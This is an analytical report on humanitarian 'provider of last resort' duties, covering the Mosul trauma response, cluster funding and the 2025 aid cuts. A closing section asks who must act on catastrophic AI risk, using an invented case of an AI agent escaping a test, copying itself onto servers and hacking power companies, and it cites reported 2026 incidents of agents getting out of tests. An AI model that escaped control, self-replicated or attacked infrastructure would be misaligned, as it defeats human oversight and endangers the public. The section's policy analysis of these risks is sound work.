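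In *The Mosul Trauma Response*, a Johns Hopkins University case study, Spiegel, Garber and colleagues (2018) concluded that the Iraqi military lacked the capacity for trauma care, the emergency treatment of severe injuries. According to *A Case Study*, a summary of their findings by Stanford University's FSI institute, the coalition also gave wounded civilians no substantial care. A month later, Fox, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) judged more harshly, in *Emergency Trauma Response to the Mosul Offensive, 2016-2017*, that both the Iraqi and the international forces had abdicated their responsibility. Relief organisations can only help if an army is unable to treat civilians, but they can also press it to change its mind if it is choosing not to. Fox and colleagues thought that the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross had tried this and failed, and that relief organisations were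 unprepared despite having had an exceptionally long time to plan.

#### How WHO filled the gap

WHO led the health cluster, but its usual partners could not or would not station medical teams with military units near the front, so it looked for organisations that would. According to Devex's *Did WHO's quest to save lives in Mosul battle get too close*, these included the charity Samaritan's Purse and NYC Medics, a US charity that had worked in natural disasters but never in a war. When nobody offered to run field hospitals in west Mosul, WHO turned to an Australian firm, Aspen Medical. In its case study, *Health and safety in times of war* (2022), Aspen Medical claims to be the first commercial company WHO contracted to deliver clinical services.

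Altaf Musani, WHO's representative in Iraq, told Devex that WHO's work in Mosul was consistent with its obligations as provider of last resort. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, later often used Mosul to explain the phrase, according to a Devex article reposted by Giving Compass. WHO carried out the duty by paying others to provide the service. But it was also filling a gap left by armies, while the IASC's procedure mainly covers gaps left by relief organisations.

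The teams worked as a chain modelled on military medicine. Medics stabilised wounded people close to the fighting, and ambulances took them to field hospitals for emergency surgery. Some then went on to larger hospitals. *Applying trauma systems concepts to humanitarian battlefield care*, based on interviews with 54 people from nearly two dozen organisations, treats relief organisations' use of these military "echelons of care" as novel. Government forces provided logistics and security.

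#### Patients and lives saved

WHO reported that the chain had referred 20,449 people from Mosul by 7 August 2017. Fox and colleagues found that this total included patients counted again at each stage, so one person who passed through three facilities could appear three times. If every patient had appeared twice, the true number would be about 10,200. Iraq's Department of Health estimated 10,000 to 12,000 "medical activities", which is also not a count of people. Fox and colleagues could not verify any total because WHO and the health cluster did not give them the detailed data they repeatedly requested.

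Spiegel and colleagues estimated that the chain saved between 1,500 and 1,800 lives. This estimate depends on how many patients would have died without the chain, which nobody could observe, and Stanford FSI is rightly cautious in its summary, writing that these lives "may have been saved". The number of civilians is much less certain than the total. According to Fox and colleagues, the estimate includes between 600 and 1,330 civilians, and most of the others were combatants. They describe combatants as the majority of those saved, but this is true only if the number of civilians was towards the lower end of that range. If 1,330 were civilians, they made up at least 74% of everyone saved.

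Fox and colleagues ran an automated telephone survey of 427 people who had been in Mosul during the battle and had needed urgent care or knew somebody who had. About half of those who needed care did not get it, mostly because there was none in their area. Just over 10% chose not to use the services available, mainly because they feared for their safety. Only a third believed that care went to those who needed it most. These percentages are rough, because 74% of respondents were men and a telephone survey misses people who died or had no phone.

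#### The dispute over neutrality and quality

Jonathan Whittall, a former project coordinator for Doctors Without Borders (MSF) south of Mosul, made the sharpest criticism. He wrote that most aid groups around the city had given up neutrality and become an extension of the US-led military operation, according to NPR's *Ethical Dilemma Over Treating Civilians Injured in the Battle for Mosul* (2018). He reported that armed medics ran some of the stabilisation points and that a few wore patches reading "Make Mosul Great Again". Aid workers depend on neutrality for their safety and for access to people on every side of a war. A side that sees medical teams as part of the enemy's army may attack them or keep them out of the next city.

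WHO could reply that neutral organisations had not offered care close to the front, and that without such care people would have died on the way to Erbil. Spiegel and colleagues accepted both points and found that WHO had filled important gaps, but also that it had challenged the principles of neutrality and independence.

Fox and colleagues examined the charge in more detail. They heard first-hand accounts of teams breaking humanitarian principles, but also of medics who refused to treat Iraqi soldiers first and insisted on treating wounded fighters from every side. They concluded that working alongside troops had not necessarily compromised every team. MSF, which commissioned the review, had a stake in the answer because it had kept its own teams at a distance from the front. But the reviewers criticised MSF for a slow start, high staff turnover and poor coordination between its branches.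 MSF recorded 20,334 emergency-room consultations, of which 4,135 were for war injuries.

Critics also complained about the quality of care. Fox and colleagues found that some of WHO's new partners gave excellent care, but volunteer groups with inexperienced staff generally could not work to a consistent standard. Spiegel and colleagues recommended that only organisations with conflict experience and training in the law of war should work near front lines, which would have ruled out at least one of the charities WHO had used. Farr (2018), a retired colonel and physician, quoted this advice in a review of the study and joked about medical contractors bidding for the work.

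Fox and colleagues judged that the operation had "unquestionably saved lives" but that repeating it would be undesirable. Besides neutrality, their reasons were that WHO had met only part of the need, had accepted high risks for staff and patients, and had acted because other institutions had failed to hold the armies to their legal duty. ICVA's worry that others would rely on a provider of last resort also applies to armies, which may plan less for wounded civilians if they expect WHO to pay for the hospitals. One battle cannot show whether they do, since the armies had fallen short before WHO stepped in.

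### The seven parts in each case

| Part | Somalia | Shelter after natural disasters | Mosul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named holder | Yes for active clusters; nobody for running camps | No: the convener coordinates but need not fill gaps | Yes: WHO |
| Defined scope | Vague: no measure of a critical gap | Clear for coordination: temporary shelter, outside conflicts | Vague: front-line surgery was new to WHO |
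| Trigger | No agreed test, and nobody invoked the duty | None for filling gaps; a notice if the federation cannot coordinate | Met in practice: the armies fell short and usual partners declined |
| Capability | Better in Bosasso than in Baidoa or Galkayo | Strong in coordination and technical advice | Bought from contractors, of uneven quality |
| Money | Short: leads appealed to donors | The federation's own, with help from OCHA in encouraging donors | Available: donors such as the European Commission were keen to pay |
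| Access | Closed in some areas, open in others | By agreement with each national society | Through Iraqi and allied forces |
| Answerability | Weak: coordinators had not shown they could replace a poor lead | To the federation's own governing bodies | Outside reviews, without WHO's detailed data |

The Somali leads and WHO had the same vaguely defined duty. WHO also had eager donors, an army that opened the road, and contractors willing to go, while the leads in much of Somalia had none of these. This supports the view that money, access and capability decide whether a lead with the duty to fill a gap does so. But the cases also differ in other ways, since Iraq had a working government, the relief organisations had months to prepare, and the clusters were a decade older. WHO also chose to use contractors when its partners refused, and another lead might have stopped after appealing for help.

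Mosul also complicates the idea that access is either present or absent. WHO could reach the wounded because one side in the battle let it in and protected its teams, and that protection led to the complaints about neutrality. In Baidoa, the evaluators could reach the settlements, but UNHCR had too few staff there to use that access. A rule based only on whether the lead can reach people would hold that it should have acted in Baidoa, which seems right, but would also treat Mosul as an easy case, which seems wrong.

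## Who could pay when a gap opened

In Mosul, WHO found donors who were keen to pay. A lead agency without such donors must find the money itself or argue that the funding condition has not been met. Its choice depends largely on how much money it can get at short notice. Donors gave money specifically for the cluster approach, but mostly for coordination.

### Money for coordination

The IASC's first global appeal for the clusters, in 2006, sought $38.6 million and received $25 million, or about 65%. *Cluster Approach Evaluation 2 Synthesis Report* (Steets, Grünewald and colleagues, 2010) counted over $57 million from this appeal and a second one, which together ran from April 2006 to March 2008. The appeals were mainly for training, stockpiles, standards and guidelines. Of the nine original clusters, logistics received the most, at $9.6 million, and health the least, at $3.5 million.

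Steets and colleagues estimated that all this cost less than 1% of humanitarian aid. They put the global appeals at 0.74% on average, and coordination within a country at about 0.6% in the Democratic Republic of Congo and the occupied Palestinian territory. Each share is below 1%, but together they would come to about 1.3% if those two places were typical. The percentages also seem to leave out what lead agencies paid from their own budgets and the time everyone spent in meetings, but coordination was still cheap compared with relief.

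Coordination was cheap partly because it did not include filling gaps. Money for coordination pays for someone to find out that a camp is short of water, but not for the water. Stockpiles are the exception, but they can fill gaps only until they run out.

In December 2005, OCHA put the IASC's *Action Plan for Implementing Humanitarian Reform* (2005) before the agency heads. Under the plan, the Emergency Relief Coordinator would appeal to donors for the cost of setting up the clusters, and money for the clusters' relief work would normally come from the ordinary appeals for each crisis. For last-resort provision, the plan offered lead agencies only the coordinators' support "in their resource mobilization efforts", meaning help in asking for money. Some donors were willing to fund the new responsibilities, but they wanted the agencies to separate these from work already covered by their normal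 mandates. A donor could easily count filling a gap as part of an agency's normal mandate.

### Where a lead agency could look

The camp in the earlier example was short of 210,000 litres of water a day. If tankers cost $10 per 1,000 litres, an invented figure, UNICEF would need $2,100 a day, or $189,000 for three months. It could look for this money in four places.

The first source of money is the country's humanitarian appeal, a joint list of projects for donors to choose from. Steets and colleagues found that clusters had made these appeals better and more coherent. But the appeal funds the water project only if a donor picks it, and donors tended to favour large international organisations. That preference would help UNICEF more than a local NGO with a tanker.

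UNICEF could also apply to the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), a global fund that donors fill in advance. Its predecessor was a revolving fund that made loans to agencies. The 2005 reform added grants, with an initial target of $250 million. The designers wanted the fund to pay out within four days of a crisis developing and to check afterwards whether agencies had used the money well. They also intended it to finance common services run by cluster leads in new or worsening crises. When Steets and colleagues studied the fund, only UN agencies could receive its grants, and most of them worked through partners. Money often took a long time to get from the agency to the NGO doing the work, so the tanker driver could still be waiting after UNICEF had quickly received its grant.

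A country pooled fund works on the same principle within one country. The fund in the Democratic Republic of Congo was large and open to everyone, including national organisations. At first the clusters helped to decide who received the money. This role gave them the means to carry out their own plans, but it also "poisoned the atmosphere", according to Steets and colleagues, because organisations traded support for one another's projects, sometimes at the expense of quality. Later the clusters only set priorities and criteria, and others chose who received the money. In 15 countries and territories OCHA also managed smaller funds for needs that the appeal had not foreseen. In the countries studied, individual organisations often used these funds, and the money only sometimes went to critical gaps in a cluster, although it seemed ideal for use as a last resort.

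The fourth place is the lead agency's own reserves. UNICEF had emergency budget lines and emergency stocks, and could borrow from its regular programmes. WFP had an "immediate response account", from which the food, logistics and telecommunications clusters could draw start-up money in the first stage of an emergency. Steets and colleagues thought that agencies with reserves like UNICEF's could be genuine providers of last resort, at least for some priority gaps. An agency with reserves can decide for itself to order the tankers today and look for a donor afterwards, whereas an agency without them has to find the donor first.

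Reserves have costs too, because if UNICEF borrows $189,000 from a regular programme and no donor repays it, children elsewhere lose that amount. Steets and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect lead agencies to cover major gaps. Most did not use their own money even for smaller gaps, and only 26% of survey respondents had seen a lead act as provider of last resort. More often, leads asked donors to pay, which made them "advocates of last resort".

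### The fund proposed in 2007

A 2007 proposal would have created a dedicated fund for last-resort work. A lead agency could have drawn on it after appealing to every partner without success, and a shortage of money would have excused the agency only once the fund was empty. The other two enabling conditions, access and security, would still have applied.

The proposal seems not to have been adopted. In 2008 the IASC kept funding as a condition and again told leads to work with the coordinator and donors to find money. Two years later, Steets and colleagues explained which leads could act from reserves, and they mentioned the agencies' own money but no common fund.

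Such a fund would have had to address the conflict of interest seen in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A lead agency that could declare a gap, judge that its partners had failed to fill it and then pay itself to do so would have a financial interest in all three decisions. Somebody else, such as the Humanitarian Coordinator, would have to approve the withdrawal from the fund. Donors might also give less to ordinary appeals if they knew that the fund could cover gaps. Neither problem looks insurmountable, and the Congolese fund dealt with the first by separating decisions about priorities from decisions about awards.

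### The cuts since 2025

After donors cut aid sharply in 2025, the duty applied at a time when almost every organisation was short of money. The Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC) cites OCHA figures showing that the UN and its partners asked for $44 billion that year and had received about $12 billion by early December. *UN sets 2026 aid appeal below 1% of global arms spending* (Bahgat, 2025) called this the lowest funding in a decade. CERF's original target of $250 million would have covered less than 1% of the shortfall of about $32 billion.

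The lead agencies lost funding along with their partners. Arab News' *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 billion in 2027* (November 2026) gives three years of figures for UNHCR.

| Appeal | Sought | Received | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All UN-coordinated appeals, 2025 | $44 billion | About $12 billion by early December | 27% |
| UNHCR, 2024 | $10.8 billion | $5.3 billion | 49% |
| UNHCR, 2025 | $10.6 billion | $3.8 billion | 36% |
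| UNHCR, 2026 | $8.5 billion | $2.9 billion by November | 34% |

UNHCR's money also pays for its work with refugees, which lies outside the clusters, so these figures do not measure how much it had available to fill gaps, but they do show how much its flexibility shrank. Its workforce fell from nearly 20,000 to just under 12,000.

The last row also looks better than it is. UNHCR's share barely changed between 2025 and 2026, but only because the agency asked for less. Its 2026 income would have been 27% of the 2025 request. The same caution applies to the whole system, because OCHA and its partners responded to the cuts by narrowing their plans. In June 2025 they issued a "hyper-prioritised" appeal limited to the most urgent needs, and they kept this approach for 2026. According to OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025), 239 million people needed help. OCHA and its partners aimed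 to reach 135 million of them for $33 billion, giving priority to 87 million, for $23 billion. OCHA wrote that the funding had forced "excruciating decisions" on it. The full request was a quarter below the $44 billion sought in 2025, and the $23 billion core was about 48% below it, so Bahgat's report that the UN had cut its appeal by more than half slightly overstates the cut even if only the core is counted.

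Later figures show no sign of improvement. *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data as U.N. seeks $8B* (Heilprin, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the UN was seeking $8 billion to reach the people most in need. *WFP plans to assist 91 million in 2027 as hunger crisis deepens* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that at least 266 million people face acute hunger, and that WFP plans to help 91 million people in 2027 if it can raise $12.1 billion.

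The shortage leaves the lead without money and can also weaken its duty. Since 2011 the duty has covered only gaps that appear in the response plan, so a narrower plan can mean a narrower duty, though how much narrower is unclear. The lead could not easily claim that the duty excludes the 48 million people who are in the full plan but outside its priority core. The 104 million people outside the plan altogether are in a weaker position. Not all of them were left out because of the cuts, since planners also leave out people whom governments or others are expected to help.

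The cluster must also identify the gap, and fewer people are left to do this. The IASC's *The Pulse of Humanitarian Coordination 2024* (2025) reports that 64% of clusters' coordinator capacity was fully dedicated in 2024, meaning that those staff had no second job. In mid-2025, the global clusters projected that this would fall to 32% by January 2026, and that the share for information management staff would fall from 50% to 20%. They thought the real outcome might be worse. Cameroon would have no fully dedicated national coordinator. Heilprin likewise described assessments and monitoring systems at risk as organisations struggled to find those most in need. A gap that nobody identifies cannot trigger the duty, so gap-filling depends partly on funding for coordination, even if a budget lists the two separately.

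The funding condition gave lead agencies an excuse nearly everywhere for not filling gaps, since they and their partners had run short of money at the same time. This evidence doesn't show how often the agencies filled gaps after 2025.

### From eleven clusters to eight

In March 2025, Tom Fletcher, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, responded to the cuts with a reform called the Humanitarian Reset. *Responsibilities, Successes, and Struggles of Education Clusters* (2026) describes it as a move from "life-sustaining" aid to locally led, life-saving aid in the immediate crisis. Fletcher also wanted simpler coordination, and Ted Chaiban of UNICEF and Gabriella Waaijman of Save the Children were responsible for proposing how to achieve it.

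Chaiban and Waaijman (2025), in *The humanitarian Reset*, found the clusters too heavy, too bureaucratic and too centred on the UN. On 9 June they proposed to reduce 11 clusters and 4 specialised sub-areas of protection to 8 clusters:

- education
- food security
- health
- nutrition
- protection, which would absorb most of its sub-areas
- water and sanitation
- shelter, camps, and housing and land rights
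- logistics and telecommunications

Early recovery would no longer have a cluster. Country teams would decide which clusters they needed, and the authors expected fewer countries to have clusters at all. They did not estimate the savings but asked for an estimate to be made later. On the 2010 figures, the savings must be small compared with the shortfall. If coordination still cost about 1.3% of aid, abolishing it entirely would have saved about $160 million in 2025, or 0.5% of the shortfall.

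Chaiban and Waaijman listed the "core functions" of clusters that they wanted to keep, but did not mention the provider of last resort. That duty has long been separate from the core functions. IOM's emergency manual describes the lead agency as provider of last resort "in addition to" supporting the six core functions. Keeping those functions therefore does not settle whether the duty continues.

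When the agency heads discussed the reform on 17 June, they broadly agreed to simplify the clusters, according to the IASC's *Bi-Annual Meeting Summary Record and Action Points* (2025). The record contains nothing on last-resort provision. The Global Nutrition Cluster confirms that the IASC later announced the cut to eight clusters, with UNICEF leading nutrition, water and sanitation, and education. Changing the leads for shelter took longer. According to the Global Shelter Cluster's *SAG Meeting Notes* (2025), from late November, IOM and the Red Cross federation were to take over in January 2026. UNHCR would hand over the global leadership but keep its commitments to the clusters it led in the field, so displaced people without shelter in those countries can still turn to UNHCR.

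Responsibility for protection is less settled. UNICEF, the UN Population Fund and others used to be the providers of last resort for specialties such as child protection and gender-based violence. UNHCR (2026) reports that, as lead of the protection cluster, it has supported bringing these specialties into the cluster. The specialist agencies might keep their last-resort duties, or UNHCR, which has lost some 40% of its staff, might take them over. Chaiban and Waaijman asked the specialists only to consider lending staff to the lead.

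The duty appears to survive, mainly because nobody has withdrawn it. According to a notice on ReliefWeb, OCHA's information service, lead agencies would keep their existing responsibilities during the reform. IOM's manual keeps the wording of the 2011 reforms almost unchanged, including the three enabling conditions and the response-plan test. UNHCR's handbook also describes global lead agencies as providers of last resort. But these are old commitments carried over, and UNHCR's handbook still lists the shelter leads from before the reform, so it is weak evidence of what the new leads have accepted. The duty also applies only where a cluster is active, so a plan to activate fewer clusters reduces its reach even if the wording stays the same.

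### Does the duty need its own money?

The simplest objection to the duty is that, without reserved money, it is only a duty to advocate, because a lead complies even if everyone it asks refuses. The leads' behaviour in Somalia supports this objection. So does the survey, in which only a small minority of respondents had seen a lead do more than advocate.

The counterargument is that an unlimited duty would leave no agency willing to lead. None could have promised to cover its share of a $32 billion shortfall, and several tried to limit what they would have to cover long before the cuts. The Red Cross federation refused open-ended obligations in 2006. The Global Shelter Cluster later restricted the last-resort duty to emergency needs, excluding longer-term housing. UNHCR's shelter guidance advises staff to contact donors early if they want the agency to lead, because it will need the money.

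Both arguments are sound, but the objection applies to an unfunded duty and the reply to an unlimited one. A duty capped at the size of a reserve avoids both problems. At the invented price of water above, $10 million would pay for about 50 gaps like the one in the camp for three months each. UNICEF and WFP accepted the duty and had reserves, which suggests that a limited commitment need not deter agencies. This evidence is thin, though, because they had also kept reserves for their own programmes. A cap might not have persuaded the federation, which also wanted to stay outside the UN's chain of accountability.

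Like insurance, a reserve can cover a gap when a supplier pulls out of one camp or a donor drops one country, because most other places don't need money at the same time. But in 2025 nearly everyone needed money at once. A coordinator who cannot feed the people already in the plan will also find it hard to set money aside for future gaps.

In 2025, the IASC's *The Humanitarian Reset Empowering Humanitarian Leadership* recommended giving Humanitarian Coordinators funds under their own authority, raising pooled funds to 50%, and having UN agencies report to the coordinator on operations. A coordinator with both money and authority over operations could pay another organisation when the lead failed to act, instead of only proposing a new lead. But the paper reflects trends in consultations rather than a consensus, and at the June meeting some agency heads worried that targets would be too ambitious.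 Signatories of the Grand Bargain (2025), an agreement between donors and aid organisations, set a lower target of at least 15% of response-plan funding for country pooled funds in 2026, and only for funds that could show progress towards better coordination and locally led aid. Fifteen percent of the $12 billion received in 2025 would be about $1.8 billion. Pooled funds pay for the planned response as well as for surprises, so a coordinator would still have to reserve some of that money for gaps nobody else fills.

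## Who is now responsible for catastrophic AI risk

A Humanitarian Coordinator with no water for a camp knows which agency to call, even if that agency turns out to have no money. Another invented example can show whether anyone would know whom to call about frontier AI. During a test, a developer loses control of an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. Copies of the agent are running on rented servers in Ireland and Ohio and breaking into power companies' computers. The developer has tried and failed to shut them down.

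Lawmakers can prepare for such a case in three ways. Under a duty to report, the developer has to tell an authority what happened. Under a power to intervene, an authority can demand that the developer do something, but may lawfully choose not to. Under a duty to act, a named body has to stop the agent or make sure somebody else does, and is at fault if it does neither. The provider of last resort has a conditional duty to act.

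As of December 2026, developers have several reporting duties, and the European Commission has a strong power to intervene. But the main AI laws in Europe and the United States do not appear to require any public body to act once the developer has failed.

### Europe: duties for developers, powers for the Commission

In the European Union, the developer has the first duty. The AI Act places extra rules on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, uses this term for a risk specific to highly capable models, arising from their reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission says these companies must notify it of their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

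The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into detailed commitments. Companies may sign it as one way of showing that they comply. Each signatory writes a safety framework that sets out how much risk it will accept, which safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous, and who in the company is responsible. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, gets access to the full framework within five business days. Signatories must also describe any government influence on the decision to go ahead with a model, but they can answer that there is none.

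Signatories report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In the example, regulators in Brussels would probably hear about the agent within days.

The Commission could then use powers it has had since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

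The European Commission's *Article 93*, from its online edition of the Act, sets out the strongest measures. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also request safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The AI Office may talk to the provider first, and if the provider offers safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

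The word "may" matters legally because the EU's courts can rule that an institution has unlawfully failed to act only if it had a duty to act. If the Commission watched the agent spread and requested nothing, it would probably not have broken the Act.

Changing "may" to "must" would not be enough, because the Commission addresses its requests to the provider, which in the example has already tried to stop the agent. Withdrawing the model would keep customers from starting new copies, but it would not switch off the copies already running. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its files, and the provider cannot recall them from other people's computers. Similarly, in humanitarian relief, whatever stopped the partners often stops the lead agency too.

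The Act may not cover the example, because the developer lost control during a test. Research and testing before a model goes on the market generally fall outside the Act. Specialists therefore doubted that it applied to the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of tests, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported. A Commission official disagreed, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules to testing itself, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that this broad reading could lead to legal disputes.

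Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit has only 36 staff, though a panel of outside scientists also supports the AI Office. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Hardwareluxx noted that by October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

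In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the first step is always to request information and that investigations can follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Requesting information first makes sense for a new regulator building a case, and a few months is too short to judge the approach, but it would be far too slow for an agent that is still spreading.

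### Three American states

In the United States, states have gone further than Congress. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk almost identically, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits a crime such as a cyberattack without supervision, or evades control. The escaped agent could meet the last two of these conditions.

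California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, according to Brookings, a research institute. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a marked departure from California's rule. In Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois limit falls to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Democrats.

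| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks from 2028 |
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
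| Public office's main tasks | Collect reports and risk summaries | Collect reports, write rules and enforce them | Collect reports, issue guidance and enforce the law |

California and Illinois send the reports to the agencies that manage floods and fires, but SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services an administrative role. The California Legislature's bill requires the office to set up one channel for developers and the public to report incidents, and another for large developers to submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), which makes even passing on a warning optional.

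New York and Illinois also mostly enforce paperwork. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes an office that oversees New York's law and runs two reporting channels. The attorney general can enforce the law, but people harmed by a model cannot sue under it, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that a large developer in Illinois may face civil penalties if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident, obtain an audit or follow its own safety framework.

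None of these accounts mentions a duty for the state to contain an escaped system, or a power to shut one down. This is fairly good evidence that there is no such power, because law firms write these summaries for developers and are unlikely to leave out that Illinois could shut down a client's model. It is weaker evidence that there is no such duty, because their clients care less about what an agency owes the public.

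### Washington and the companies' promises

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a House Democrat was still rewriting the main bill, the FRONTIER Act, at the end of November. It also describes a business leaders' group that wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which suggests that the group thinks existing powers are not enough.

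President Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it adds no regulatory requirements. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control that each company promises to put in place:

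- technical controls that monitor its models and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board

The accord places the first responsibility on companies, since "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It has no fifth layer to fall back on if all four fail. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditor. Each company therefore chooses its own. Each company's promises also cover only its own models, so Google has promised nothing about an agent that escapes from Meta, whereas a cluster lead is responsible for a whole sector.

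The companies' safety frameworks have the same limits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets the levels of danger at which the company will add safeguards. A company can also change its framework when it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. State law makes these promises somewhat firmer, because a company may have to pay a penalty for breaking its own framework. But the company still writes the framework, and it is no longer bound by a pledge after removing it.

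The closest thing to a federal lead agency is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force that will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Clayton is one of its four leaders, who also include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior defence official. They have 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, Clayton is also responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI.

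The task force's response plan could name the agency that must act, but until the plan is published, the task force is only required to write it. The Justice Department has also set up a task force, and National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its work as coordinating investigations and lawsuits. Prosecutors could charge someone who misused an AI agent, most likely after the harm was done.

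### Bodies that work across borders

Copies of the agent are running in two countries, which may be a reason to give the duty to an international body. Axios reported that the United States and China agreed, after a summit in September 2026, to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks. The channel would let one government warn the other, but a warning does not oblige either to shut anything down. It also would not connect Ireland with Ohio, because it is only between the United States and China.

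The other candidates mostly study or discuss the problem:

- **The network of AI safety institutes.** Government testers use it to share methods and findings. Samwald and colleagues name the network as a possible source of information on risks, but it cannot give a developer orders.
- **The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue.** The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence, and governments discuss AI policy in the Dialogue.
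- **The Council of Europe convention on AI.** Countries that join must adopt measures to assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They choose the measures themselves, and no international body takes over if they fail.
- **WHO, for a disease outbreak.** Governments must notify it of outbreaks that may become international emergencies, and it can issue recommendations that do not bind them. In a country with an active health cluster, it would also be provider of last resort for the patients' care, but not for the AI system that helped to cause the outbreak.

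### Do governments already hold the duty?

All of these arrangements concern AI or disease, but general law may be a better guide to who is responsible. Fire brigades don't need a special law to put out a fire that someone started with a chatbot's help. Governments already have police, soldiers, cyber-security agencies and emergency powers, and many have a legal duty to protect life from any threat. If that duty covers the escaped agent, a new duty might only repeat it.

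This argument is strongest in Europe. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to protect life as well as refrain from taking it. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state breaches this duty when its authorities know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from a criminal, and fail to take reasonable steps within their powers.

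The court has also applied the duty to dangerous industrial sites. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum beside it, two years after experts had warned the authorities about the gas. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the court found that Turkey had violated the right to life. By the same reasoning, even without any AI law, Irish officials who knew that the agent was about to cut off a hospital's power would have to take reasonable steps, such as ordering the hosting company to switch off its servers.

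Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also requires the EU and its members to act jointly if a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster strikes a member country. That country's government can invoke the clause once it has tried the existing means and the crisis clearly overwhelms it. This is closer to a provider of last resort than anything in the AI laws, because others must step in when the government first responsible falls short. But the affected country has to ask for help, and the duty is shared among 27 governments and the EU's institutions.

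The argument is much weaker in the United States, where all six companies that signed the accord have their headquarters. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's due process clause does not generally oblige a state to protect people from private violence. Presidents and governors can declare emergencies but are not obliged to. A governor of Ohio who did nothing about the servers would probably be accountable to voters rather than to the courts.

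Even in Europe, the duty has gaps. It falls on the state as a whole, so the police, the energy regulator and the cyber-security agency can each assume that another is dealing with the problem. The Istanbul judgment came 11 years after the explosion. Responsibility is also clearer for the effects of a catastrophe than for its source. Hospitals know that they must treat the injured and grid operators know that they must restore power, but it is less obvious who must find every copy of an AI agent and shut it down. Some police forces have relevant skills, having dismantled networks of hijacked computers such as Emotet in 2021, but they chose that target and prepared for it at length.

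Humanitarian relief had much the same arrangement before 2005, when states were responsible for disaster victims but no agency clearly had to run the camps. The comparison slightly overstates the case against today's arrangements, because many of those states were poor or had driven the people out themselves, while Ireland and the United States are rich and have good reason to protect their own power supply.

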